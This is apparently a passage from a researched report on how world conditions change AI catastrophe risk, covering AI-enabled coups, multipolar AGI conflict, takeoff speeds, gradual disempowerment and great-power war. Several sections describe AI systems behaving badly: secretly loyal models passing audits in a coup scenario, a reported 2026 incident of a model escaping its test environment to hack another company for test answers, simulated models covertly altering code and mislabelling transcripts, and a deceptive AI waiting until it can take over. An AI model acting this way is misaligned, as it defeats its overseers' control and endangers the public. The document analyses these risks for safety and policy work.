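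Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade freely grow together as one bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it. A country needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

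Davidson is more convinced by the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. They could buy a robot and take it apart, hack the company that designed it, or train their own AI on the outputs of American models. American AI companies would also want to use factories and workers abroad, so foreign factories would make many of the new machines. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely version is an American-led bloc that outgrows authoritarian countries by extending today's controls on chip exports.

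A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects copying to become much harder once AI does all the research, because no human employees would be left to leak secrets. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo.

This supposedly peaceful route may not stay peaceful, because rivals whose share of the world economy was collapsing would have good reason to attack while they still could. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis. Rivals might be especially alarmed if the leader began claiming resources in space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured much of the rest could make a temporary lead permanent.

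### One superintelligence or several

Misaligned AI would produce a singleton only if one system defeated or absorbed its rivals. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of how likely this is. In their basic model, the first AGI prepares an attack that would permanently disable the second, while the second prepares a defence. The attack takes time A, the defence takes time D, and the second AGI starts after a lag of L. The first AGI wins if A < L + D.

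If the second AGI lags the first by an average of 60 days, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3 days, the first AGI strikes long before the second has started, and the probability of a single winner is almost 100%. If the average lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30 days, the second AGI is usually ready to defend itself by day 18, and the probability falls to about 0.3%. In this model, even the few months that separate the leading American AI companies would be a decisive lead if an attack took only a few weeks.

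The model assumes that both AGIs take the same time to become dangerous, so the length of that time does not affect the result. Bostrom thinks changes in the pace of progress during that time matter, since a six-month lead gives a much larger advantage if progress speeds up near the end. He is probably right if the outcome of an attack depends on the two systems' relative strength, which the basic model leaves out.

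An AGI also has to decide whether attacking is worth the risk. Suppose it values victory at 1, leaving its rival alone at 0.5 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 50%. If a failed attack would do it less harm, so that it values that outcome at 0.4, it will attack if it thinks its chance is above about 17%. Increasing the harm an attacker suffers when it fails, for example through retaliation or lost trade, should therefore make a single winner less likely.

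Having more AGIs has a similar effect, because the attacker must defeat them all. An attacker with an independent 80% chance of beating each of five rivals would have a 33% chance of beating all five. An AGI that did not know whether it was ahead would also have more reason to defend itself, since a stronger rival might already be preparing to attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mostly assume that AGIs will not settle their differences by bargaining, because the weaker one has no reason to trust the stronger one to keep a promise. But if AGIs could make agreements that they were unable to break, several of them might act as one, which would make them a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Humanity might then gain nothing from their having started as rivals.

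The two philosophers tentatively think that several superintelligences would be safer than one. If each AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single dominant AGI would probably be misaligned. In a large population, about 10% of the AGIs would be aligned and could join coalitions to protect humanity. They accept that people might still die in long wars between AIs, and that having more AGI projects makes it harder to agree not to build AGI.

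But if the AGIs' failures were strongly correlated, humanity might still have only about a 10% chance of having any allies among them. Even if a tenth of the AGIs were friendly, the other nine-tenths could defeat them.

### Coups with AI

People might also use aligned AI to take power for themselves. A dictator today needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote, describes how AI could remove this limit on their power.

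A head of state might insist that military robots obey him personally. The chief of an AI company could have systems trained to be secretly loyal to her, and they could pass that loyalty on to later generations, including those that eventually run the army. A few people might also keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a campaign, hack military robots or secretly build new weapons. A coup could succeed without a fully automated army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some coups have needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

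A coup in the country that leads in AI could give the new ruler control of the whole world if that country's lead were large enough. He could replace even his closest allies with machines and use AI to pursue his goals indefinitely, an outcome called lock-in.

An existing world government would be an even more valuable target, because whoever captured it would have no foreign opponents. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, that outside auditors check AI systems for secret loyalties, and that no single person command enough robots to stage a coup. A world government could adopt all these measures, but it would have to resist the temptation to put everything under one command.

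Kastner's scenario follows the chief executive of a fictional company, OpenBrain, who fears that the government will push him aside. He has an unmonitored AI that refuses no request. It trains the company's next model to be secretly loyal to him while he switches off the security systems that would detect this. When the president sets up an oversight committee a few weeks later, the AI is already advising its members. It persuades the government to merge the rival American projects into OpenBrain, passes safety audits and gradually makes the chief executive the real ruler of the United States.

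Members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming AI itself does not take over. If the chance of AI takeover were 30%, the overall probability would be 1.4% to 14%. Including groups of plotters would raise it. The highest guess is ten times the lowest, so the estimates are mainly evidence that the people who wrote the scenario take it seriously and disagree about how likely it is.

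The coup scenario requires that developers can give an AI the goals they want but nobody else can check what those goals are. It also requires one company to have a commanding lead and a chief executive who wants to rule. The AI Futures Project thinks a concerned government could prevent this kind of coup much more easily than misalignment, by monitoring everyone at the company, including the chief executive. It also considers such a coup less likely if alignment proves hard enough to require a government-organised slowdown, because officials would then already be inside the company.

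One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubts that subtle political manipulation would be enough for a takeover. The commenter guesses that it would multiply the odds of success by ten at most, for example from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. The commenter has low confidence in this guess, which covers only subtle manipulation and not other routes such as a military coup.

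A would-be dictator also has to trust his AI. Kastner points out that an AI helping someone take power looks much the same from the outside as one that plans to betray him afterwards. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that an attempted coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, since the plotters could not easily ask other people to help control the systems. Attempts at dictatorship may therefore end in AI takeover, even if the dictator wanted to rule only one country.

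### The danger of attempting dominance

A project that seems likely to rule the world gives everyone else a reason to stop it. MacAskill and Hadshar think countries outside the project might steal its model weights, skip safety work to catch up or attack its data centres. They recommend sharing the benefits of AGI widely and credibly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty. The sharing could start straight away, but a promise is much harder to believe when the country making it will soon be strong enough to break it without consequences.

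In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if the United States launched a Manhattan Project to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, rival powers would sabotage it before it could succeed. Such thinking has precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had nuclear weapons, and American officials in the 1960s considered attacking China's nuclear programme.

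"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes using this danger as a deterrent, in a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each power would know that if it made an aggressive bid for dominance, its rivals would disable its project, with cyberattacks if possible and by bombing data centres if necessary. Plan A relies on a similar threat to enforce a treaty, but MAIM needs no treaty. If MAIM worked, it would usually stop a leading project from becoming a world government.

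Deterrence also matters because a race for dominance can make AI development less safe. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that leaders might accept a chance of 10% or more of losing control of their own AI if they thought losing to a rival would be just as bad.

Critics doubt that governments could see enough to make deterrence work. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a scenario in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service, and American officials sabotage the project because they mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. Officials could also miss a breakthrough in algorithms because the number of chips had not changed. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials partly because clever design had made up for less computing power.

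Arnold adds that spies would have to follow many laboratories at once, that a breakthrough might come too quickly for anyone to respond, and that spying to monitor a rival is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its secrets. Each side might then attack first because it expected the other to do the same. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says the basic requirement is a level of AI progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human systems. If no such level exists, the threat of sabotage creates a risk of war without preventing superintelligence.

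*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. If so, the threat of sabotage already exists, and governments can only make it more or less stable. This is a good answer to the claim that abandoning Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would remove the danger, but it does not solve the problem of detecting a breakthrough in time.

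A bid for dominance can increase the total risk of catastrophe even if a successful singleton would reduce it. Suppose the risk is 20% in a divided world and 5% under a successful singleton, and that a bid succeeds half the time. A world that survives the bid then faces an average risk of 12.5%. If the bid itself carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, through war or rushed AI, the total risk is 10% + 90% × 12.5%, or about 21%, slightly more than without the bid. In this example, the bid reduces the total risk only if its own risk is below about 8.6%.

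Trying to negotiate a world government before advanced AI is developed would probably be much less dangerous. If the talks failed, the countries would still be rivals, but none of them would have had to rush an AI project or bomb a data centre.

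## How an economy and politics already remade by AI would change the risk

Even if no single power ever dominates the world, weaker AI systems may have transformed it before the first superintelligence arrives. By then, these systems might run most factories, advise most governments and control many weapons. Some of these changes would lower the risk of catastrophe and others would raise it. How many of them happen first depends on how long AI takes to go from useful to overwhelmingly powerful.

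### Sudden and gradual transitions

Researchers call this period the takeoff, and Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual one in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He predicts that world output will double over a full four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The world economy now grows at about 3% a year, so it doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19% a year, and people would notice something extraordinary was happening.

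Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Someone will therefore probably build a slightly worse AGI first, and it would change the economy and the military balance almost as much as AGI would. In a gradual takeoff of this kind, AI matters sooner than in a fast one, because the weaker systems already have large effects.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, expects a much more abrupt change. He points out that human brains evolved gradually from those of ape-like ancestors, yet chimpanzees have nothing like a slightly worse version of human civilisation. He thinks AI might cross a similar threshold, perhaps when it becomes able to improve itself. He also expects weaker AI to have little effect on output, because regulation and habit would slow its use in fields such as medicine and housebuilding. Christiano replies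 that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful and should profit from every intermediate step. But Christiano himself still thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Steady progress in AI can also produce a sudden change in the economy, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows with some simple arithmetic. Suppose human output stays at 100, AI can do anything people can do, and AI's output triples every year:

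| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth on the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, then doubles in a single year. This takeoff narrowly fails Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff, although AI improved at the same rate throughout. In year 1, an economist looking only at growth would have seen nothing unusual.

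A model by Tom Davidson of Forethought falls between the two views. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Companies could install a lot of AI in three years, but governments often take that long to pass and enforce one major law, so the world would face most of the new dangers with few of the new safeguards in place.

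The risk also depends on the order in which AI takes over different kinds of work. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, and that it would be much better for the world if they automated them last. If AI can do AI research while people still do most other work, an intelligence explosion could start in an economy much like today's. Superintelligence could then arrive as suddenly as Yudkowsky expects, even if intelligence has no natural threshold.

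### What weaker AI could do for safety

The most important benefit of a gradual transition might be that AIs could help with safety research. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade without AI help. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years.

Those same AIs could also speed up dangerous research. Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment would take another ten years and superintelligence would take five. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, alignment takes a year and superintelligence takes six months, so superintelligence still comes first. The problem is worse if people must check some of the alignment work. If checking takes up two of the ten years, alignment takes at least two years however fast the AIs think. AI labour therefore helps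 most when somebody holds back capabilities while the safety work catches up.

The AIs doing the research would also have to be trustworthy. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulated workplaces in which advanced models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. A model that mislabelled safety data could pass its own faults on to its successor. The simulations do not show how often models would do such things in ordinary work, but they show that developers cannot assume AI labour is honest. Astral Codex Ten explains that in Plan A, developers would first use partly trusted AIs to make AI researchers that do not fake their work, and only then rely on AIs for tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work.

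Trusted AI could also strengthen the world's defences by fixing software flaws, developing vaccines and monitoring other AI systems. Kokotajlo mostly expects well-funded defenders with better AI to defeat terrorists and criminals. His main exception is engineered pandemics, because a single effective pathogen might be very hard to stop. Such defences would help against a misaligned superintelligence only if they were not too far behind it. An AI slightly better than its guards might fail to get past them, but if its abilities had jumped far beyond theirs, they might not even recognise it as an attacker.

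A gradual transition would also give people experience of real failures. In 2026, an OpenAI model used unknown software flaws to escape from a test environment and hack another company, Hugging Face, in search of the test's answers. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, discussed the incident that September in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training after a wave of similar incidents.

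Companies and governments respond to failures they can see, but Kokotajlo worries about hidden ones. A misaligned AI that understood its situation might behave well until it no longer needed to. In that case, developers would learn from years of small accidents how to fix careless AIs but not deceptive ones.

Political institutions might adapt too, but not necessarily well. In the Plan A scenario, disruption to jobs helps make AI the main issue in the 2028 US election, and the new president then seeks a deal with China. A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* thinks such an election would favour the simplest dramatic proposal, which might be for the government to take over the AI companies. The commenter points out that the United States once banned alcohol outright. A government takeover would concentrate power, as any single national project would.

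### Dependence on AI

Firms and governments have strong economic reasons to let AI act on its own. RAND, an American research organisation, simulated the economy from 2025 to 2045 and found that growth averaged 3.8 percentage points a year higher with autonomous AI agents than with AI limited to tools. The simulations assume that alignment succeeds, so they show the economic incentive to give AI autonomy but not the danger of doing so.

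The more work AI does, the more it costs to switch it off. If AI produced 5% of a country's output, shutting it down for a month to investigate a suspected fault would cost about 0.4% of a year's output. If it produced 95%, the same shutdown would cost about 8%, and few people might still know how to do the work. A government with ambiguous evidence of misalignment would be much more likely to wait for proof in the second case.

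Automation would also make a takeover physically easier. Today, a misaligned superintelligence would need human help for almost everything, because people run the power stations, repair the machines and fight the wars. If robots did this work, the superintelligence could gain control of an economy or an army by hacking it. Governments could reduce this danger by using AI from several suppliers and keeping some essential services under manual control. But rivals that automated more of their forces might have faster and cheaper armies, so each government would have a reason to automate more than it thought wise.

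Events would also move faster. A transformed economy would have far more computing power, which is why Forethought estimates that if Plan A broke down in 2040, an intelligence explosion might take less than a day. Even without an explosion, an economy that doubled every year would grow 16-fold during a four-year presidential term. Kokotajlo expects AI advisers to help people keep up, but thinks human thought would still limit how fast society could change.

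### Losing influence without a takeover

People who can refuse to work have some power over those who need their work. Kokotajlo fears that governments would care less about citizens who were "just mouths to feed". Economists studying advanced AI give some reason to expect citizens to end up in that position. In a review of the research, Trammell and Korinek find that AI which increases production typically speeds up growth and reduces workers' share of income. In Restrepo's model, that share falls towards zero as computing power grows, and wages approach the cost of the computing needed to do the same work.

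Workers could lose this share without becoming poor. Suppose they now earn 60 of every 100 units of output. In *AI 2040*, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, which would turn 100 units into 20,000. If total wages tripled to 180, workers would be much richer but earn less than 1% of output. A general strike, which would once have paralysed the country, would barely affect production.

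*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people control them directly, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. As AI replaces people in each of these roles, this dependence disappears, and people's direct control may weaken too.

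When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in others too. A company that makes its money without human workers might use it to lobby for laws that favour automation, while AI-made media persuades the public that the laws are sensible. This can happen even if no AI deceives anyone or seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose their influence permanently, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody had intended it.

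The main objection is that people with aligned AI advisers would see this coming and could vote to stop it while their votes still counted. People can also have power without working. Pensioners, for example, have great political influence in many democracies.

This is a good objection to the idea that disempowerment is inevitable, but a warning does not solve a coordination problem. An honest AI adviser might tell a manager that society would be better off if every firm kept its human staff, but that her firm would go bankrupt if it alone did so. A law could bind all the firms in one country, but binding foreign competitors would require a treaty or a singleton. Pensioners, meanwhile, live in states that still depend on younger people who work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

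States that live on oil revenue give some idea of what might happen when a government doesn't need its people's labour. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that people should secure their political rights and their share of AI's profits before they lose their economic importance. A gradual transition would give them more time.

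### Damage that accumulates

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another way a slow transition could go wrong. On the usual, "decisive" view, an existential catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. Kasirzadeh instead describes an "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The harms she considers include manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. Accumulative risk ends with the world's systems breaking down, whereas gradual disempowerment could leave them running smoothly but without regard for people.

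Suppose each extra point of severity makes a shock half as likely. A society that can withstand anything below 10 points then has about a 0.1% chance of a fatal shock each year. If years of fraud, disinformation and political conflict reduce its resilience to 5 points, that chance rises to about 3% a year, even though the shocks are no worse than before.

It is hard to tell how close a society is to such a collapse. Kasirzadeh says that setting critical thresholds would require risk assessment, historical evidence, expert opinion and continual monitoring, and she leaves that task to other work. Without thresholds, almost any bad news about AI could seem to support the hypothesis. Societies also repair themselves. Banks improve their security after a fraud, and Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed at least a third of its people. To cause an existential catastrophe, the damage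 would have to accumulate faster than people could repair it and prevent any later recovery.

Accumulated damage therefore seems more likely to raise the risk of other catastrophes than to cause one by itself. A government that had lost its citizens' trust would find it harder to enforce a ban on dangerous AI or organise a response to a pandemic. Treating AI takeover, war and social decline as independent would leave these effects out of a risk estimate.

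### The economy in Plan A

In the Plan A scenario, much of this transformation happens while AI stays at about the level of the best human experts. Output grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and governments later use tradable limits on computing power to cap growth at one doubling a year.

Only 8% of Americans still have jobs, so a "citizens' dividend" replaces wages for most people. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, the dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for the extreme fall in most prices. Kokotajlo compares the AI on sale to packaged food, because equivalent products compete for customers and rules require each maker to disclose the ingredients.

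The pause does the most to prevent an AI takeover, because guards may be able to contain expert-level AIs that are not fully aligned. The data centres' connections to the outside world would be so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades, and guards would search visitors for USB drives. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything the systems did and report suspicious behaviour to people. Other teams would test these defences by trying to break them. The Astral Codex Ten post accepts that none of these measures would contain a superintelligence.

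Having several AI suppliers mainly protects people from dictatorship. A company with a monopoly on AI could subtly bias its advice before an election, but if there were several equally good systems, voters could compare their answers. The drawback is that more people could get expert-level help in fields such as biology. In the scenario, governments respond by restricting the riskiest AI-assisted work to heavily monitored economic zones.

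Growth has a more mixed effect. It pays for the dividend and gives every country a reason to keep to the agreement, but it can also upset the balance of power. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. The cap on growth and the shared monitoring of economic zones are meant to prevent this.

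The loss of jobs would protect people only in that AIs that replace human researchers can do safety work the humans couldn't. A dividend of $1.6 million would make people rich, but they would depend on governments that no longer needed their labour. They could still vote, and competition between AI suppliers would make it harder for anyone to manipulate them, but without jobs they could not strike to defend the dividend.

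Around 2040, once everyone is very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them final control over matters such as nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make ordinary policy, but an AI could refuse to launch missiles for a president attempting a coup. This would greatly reduce the danger from human rulers. But a hidden fault in the AIs could be fatal, and by then it might be too late to take the power back.

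Most of the protection in Plan A therefore comes from the agreement, not the transformed economy. If AI remade the economy as much without an agreement, unemployment would be similar and there would be just as many chips, but nothing would keep AI at expert level or prevent control of it from becoming concentrated. Kokotajlo fears that one to three companies could then take nearly all the jobs and choose their AIs' values in private.

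### How far the transformation had gone by December 2026

By December 2026, AI had changed AI development much more than it had changed the rest of the economy. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, noted in a list of criticisms of Anthropic that its model Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Dario Amodei replied that this was ordinary business. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

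Other work has changed less. In July, Kokotajlo said there were still many well-paid software engineers, although much of their job was now managing AI agents. Almost half of all Americans, including children and pensioners, still have jobs, compared with 8% in the Plan A scenario. World output is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year that Christiano's four-year doubling would require.

GDP is 32% higher by 2030 in the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. An economy doubling every year would grow that much in about five months. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If he is right about the research and the Anthropic Institute is roughly right about the economy, the intelligence explosion will begin before AI has transformed most industries.

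The world would be in a bad position, with enough AI in its laboratories to start an explosion but little of the experience, defence or institutional change that a longer transition could provide. A misaligned AI would at least have fewer robot armies and automated factories to seize.

### Whether a safe record carries over

In a transformed world, years of using AI without a catastrophe would be less reassuring if the AI systems had been incapable of causing one. Those systems might also have been safe, but their record would be weak evidence of it.

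METR considered a similar problem in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

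The reason a risk is low matters more than the figure. Imagine two models, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Model A has a 10% chance of attempting a takeover and a 1% chance of succeeding if it tries. Model B has a 0.2% chance of trying and a 50% chance of succeeding. If their successors are just as likely to try but have an 80% chance of success, the risk is 8% from A's successor and 0.16% from B's. METR's review suggests that the models of 2026 are more like A, because the risk from them is low more because they are weak than because they behave well.

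The margin may also be shrinking. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but says the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

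Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as evidence that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. It also lists two limitations of this evidence: capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Cotra adds that when a company reports good scores on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or merely taught it to pass the tests. She thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

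Good behaviour by today's models still has some value. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", but that he remained very worried about future ones. The Astral Codex Ten post gives some reasons why behaviour might get worse as AIs become more capable: they will act more independently, scheme more coherently and have options that they never encountered in training.

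Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, wants AIs to behave well even on a "dangerous input", his term for a situation in which an AI could successfully go rogue. The central difficulty is that developers can't safely test this by giving an AI a real opportunity to take over. They can check how it behaves when it has no chance of succeeding, and a long record with weaker AI consists almost entirely of such situations.

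Some lessons would carry over anyway. Engineers would have learned how to secure data centres and investigate incidents, and governments might have learned to inspect AI companies. Small increases in capability between models would also help, because an impatient misaligned AI might act while only partly capable and fail. But if a misaligned AI was patient enough to wait, its record would look the same as an aligned AI's until it acted.

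## How an earlier war, collapse or AI accident would change the risk

Before anyone builds superintelligence, the world might go through a war between great powers, a collapse of industrial civilisation or a serious AI accident. If humanity survived, the shock would have changed who builds advanced AI, how quickly, and how far governments trust one another. These effects often pull in opposite directions:

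| | Great-power war | Collapse and recovery | AI accident or failed takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and timing | Fewer chips, but more state money for military AI | A delay of generations or centuries | Perhaps a shutdown, with secret projects continuing |
| Trust between states | Usually falls | Hard to predict, since the states may be new | Depends on whom governments blame |
| Institutions | The victors redesign them | Survivors rebuild them, perhaps with worse values | Mostly survive |
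| Will to regulate AI | Weak during the war, perhaps stronger afterwards | Depends on what caused the collapse | Rises, then may fade |

### A war between great powers

80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of a war between great powers before 2050 at about one in three. Over the past 500 years there have been about two such wars a century, which implies roughly a 2% chance each year. At that rate, the chance of one by the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research, is about 4%. A war is much more likely to come before superintelligence if superintelligence is decades away.

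However, AI could make the war happen sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that analysts since Thucydides have seen sudden shifts in power as a cause of war, and AI could shift power very suddenly. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that a state losing the race might accept some risk of nuclear retaliation if a limited attack could eliminate its rival's lead.

This makes P(catastrophe | war) hard to interpret. If wars mostly happen in worlds that were already racing, the figure will be high even if the war itself adds no danger.

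A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would probably affect AI first by causing a shortage of chips, because the world depends on Taiwan for the most advanced ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that this would damage the West's ability to develop AI much more than China's. The American lead would then shrink, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller.

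Strikes on data centres would make the surviving chip factories even more valuable, because whoever held them could rebuild fastest. If factories add 3% to the world's stock of chips each month and a war destroys 90% of that stock, a month's output equals 30% of what is left.

But a shortage of chips might not slow dangerous research. Tse (2018), in *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, notes that wars typically speed up technological progress, often through public investment, and make countries more willing to take risks to develop a technology first. His example is India, which started a nuclear weapons programme after its 1962 war with China. If a war halved a country's supply of chips, but the government raised the share used for AI research from 20% to 60%, AI researchers would have 50% more computing power than before.

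Role-playing games suggest that a chip shortage would have only a limited effect. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and companies racing to build advanced AI. Taiwan often came up, and players sometimes used force over it, but it did not decide the outcome. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the simulated world less stable.

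The effect on trust is easier to predict. 80,000 Hours notes that China broke off climate talks with the United States in 2022 over American actions concerning Taiwan. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then kept investing in biological weapons for decades. An AI treaty could fail in either way. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a war over Taiwan might end the openness that Plan A needs, even if AI had nothing to do with the fighting. Each country would then fear that the other was racing again, and would probably start racing itself.

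The peace after a great war could bring better institutions or worse ones. The Allied victory in 1945 preceded a wave of democratisation, but an authoritarian state that won the next great war could use modern surveillance to entrench its power worldwide. The victor, whether democratic or authoritarian, might be strong enough to stop other countries' AI projects.

The war lowers the risk from AI only if the delay reduces the risk by more than the added hostility between countries increases it. Suppose building superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and safety research lowers this by one percentage point a year. A war that delays superintelligence by five years, without interrupting the research, reduces the risk to 15%. But if hostility after the war raises that risk by half, it becomes 22.5%. In this example, the war lowers the overall risk only if hostility raises the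 15% risk by less than a third.

Existing work on great-power war doesn't supply these numbers. The 80,000 Hours profile discusses AI mainly as a cause of war and as a weapon. It estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance that a war seriously damages humanity's long-term future this century, counting only direct effects. It also mentions that a breakdown in coordination might lead someone to deploy a catastrophically dangerous AI system by mistake, but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

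Smaller wars might also affect the risk. The world had 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most in a dataset that goes back to 1946. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) suggests three ways in which such wars could make it easier to lose control of AI. An army under pressure might deploy a system without proper testing. A government weakened by years of fighting might let AI do the work of missing officials and officers. In a war involving many people and AI agents, it might be hard to notice that an agent had gone wrong, or to tell whose it was.

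Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work and do not quantify it. Armies want weapons that behave predictably, which gives them some reason to be careful. The argument also applies only if very capable AI spreads beyond the great powers.

### Why two world wars did not produce a world government

Bostrom suggests that a catastrophe could speed up the formation of a singleton by showing people what happens when countries fail to coordinate. He points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations, the two most ambitious attempts at a limited world government, grew directly out of the two world wars.

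Neither body had the powers of a singleton. The League had no army, its council needed unanimity for most decisions, and the United States never joined. When the League condemned Japan's conquest of Manchuria, Japan left. The UN Security Council can authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Under the UN Charter, countries were also supposed to sign agreements making troops available to the council, but none ever did. The UN can't tax anyone, so it depends on contributions from its members.

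The world wars gave governments a strong reason to prevent another war, but they also left several victors with powerful armies. Those victors wrote the postwar rules, and none of them wanted an international body that could overrule it. This was still true after the atomic bomb, when the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a US proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

A catastrophe therefore seems much more likely to produce new institutions than a singleton. To produce a singleton, it would probably also have to remove the powers that could refuse to join, or leave one country far ahead of the rest. Even then, the leading country might not try to rule the world. The United States did not try in 1945, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

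Two cases are a small sample, and controlling AI might require less than a world government. A body with authority over chips and data centres could leave taxes, borders and most armies to national governments. The great powers might accept such a body more readily than they would have accepted a stronger UN, though each would still want a veto.

### Collapse and recovery

A worse war, or an engineered pandemic, could destroy industrial civilisation without killing everyone. Chip factories would close, the remaining chips would eventually fail, and AI would pose almost no risk until the survivors had rebuilt most of a modern economy.

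Recovery from a collapse might take centuries. According to *How long until recovery after collapse*, most population declines in a study of early societies took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest took about 2,000. Societies that had suffered more declines tended to recover faster, so ours may recover more slowly because it has little experience of collapse. But these figures measure population, which is a poor guide to how long it would take to rebuild a chip industry. Survivors would have much more to rebuild than an early farming society did, but they would also have books explaining how.

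A collapse followed by a long recovery would greatly reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe this century. The probability that AI ever causes one would fall only if the second attempt to build advanced AI were safer than the first, or if humanity never recovered, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

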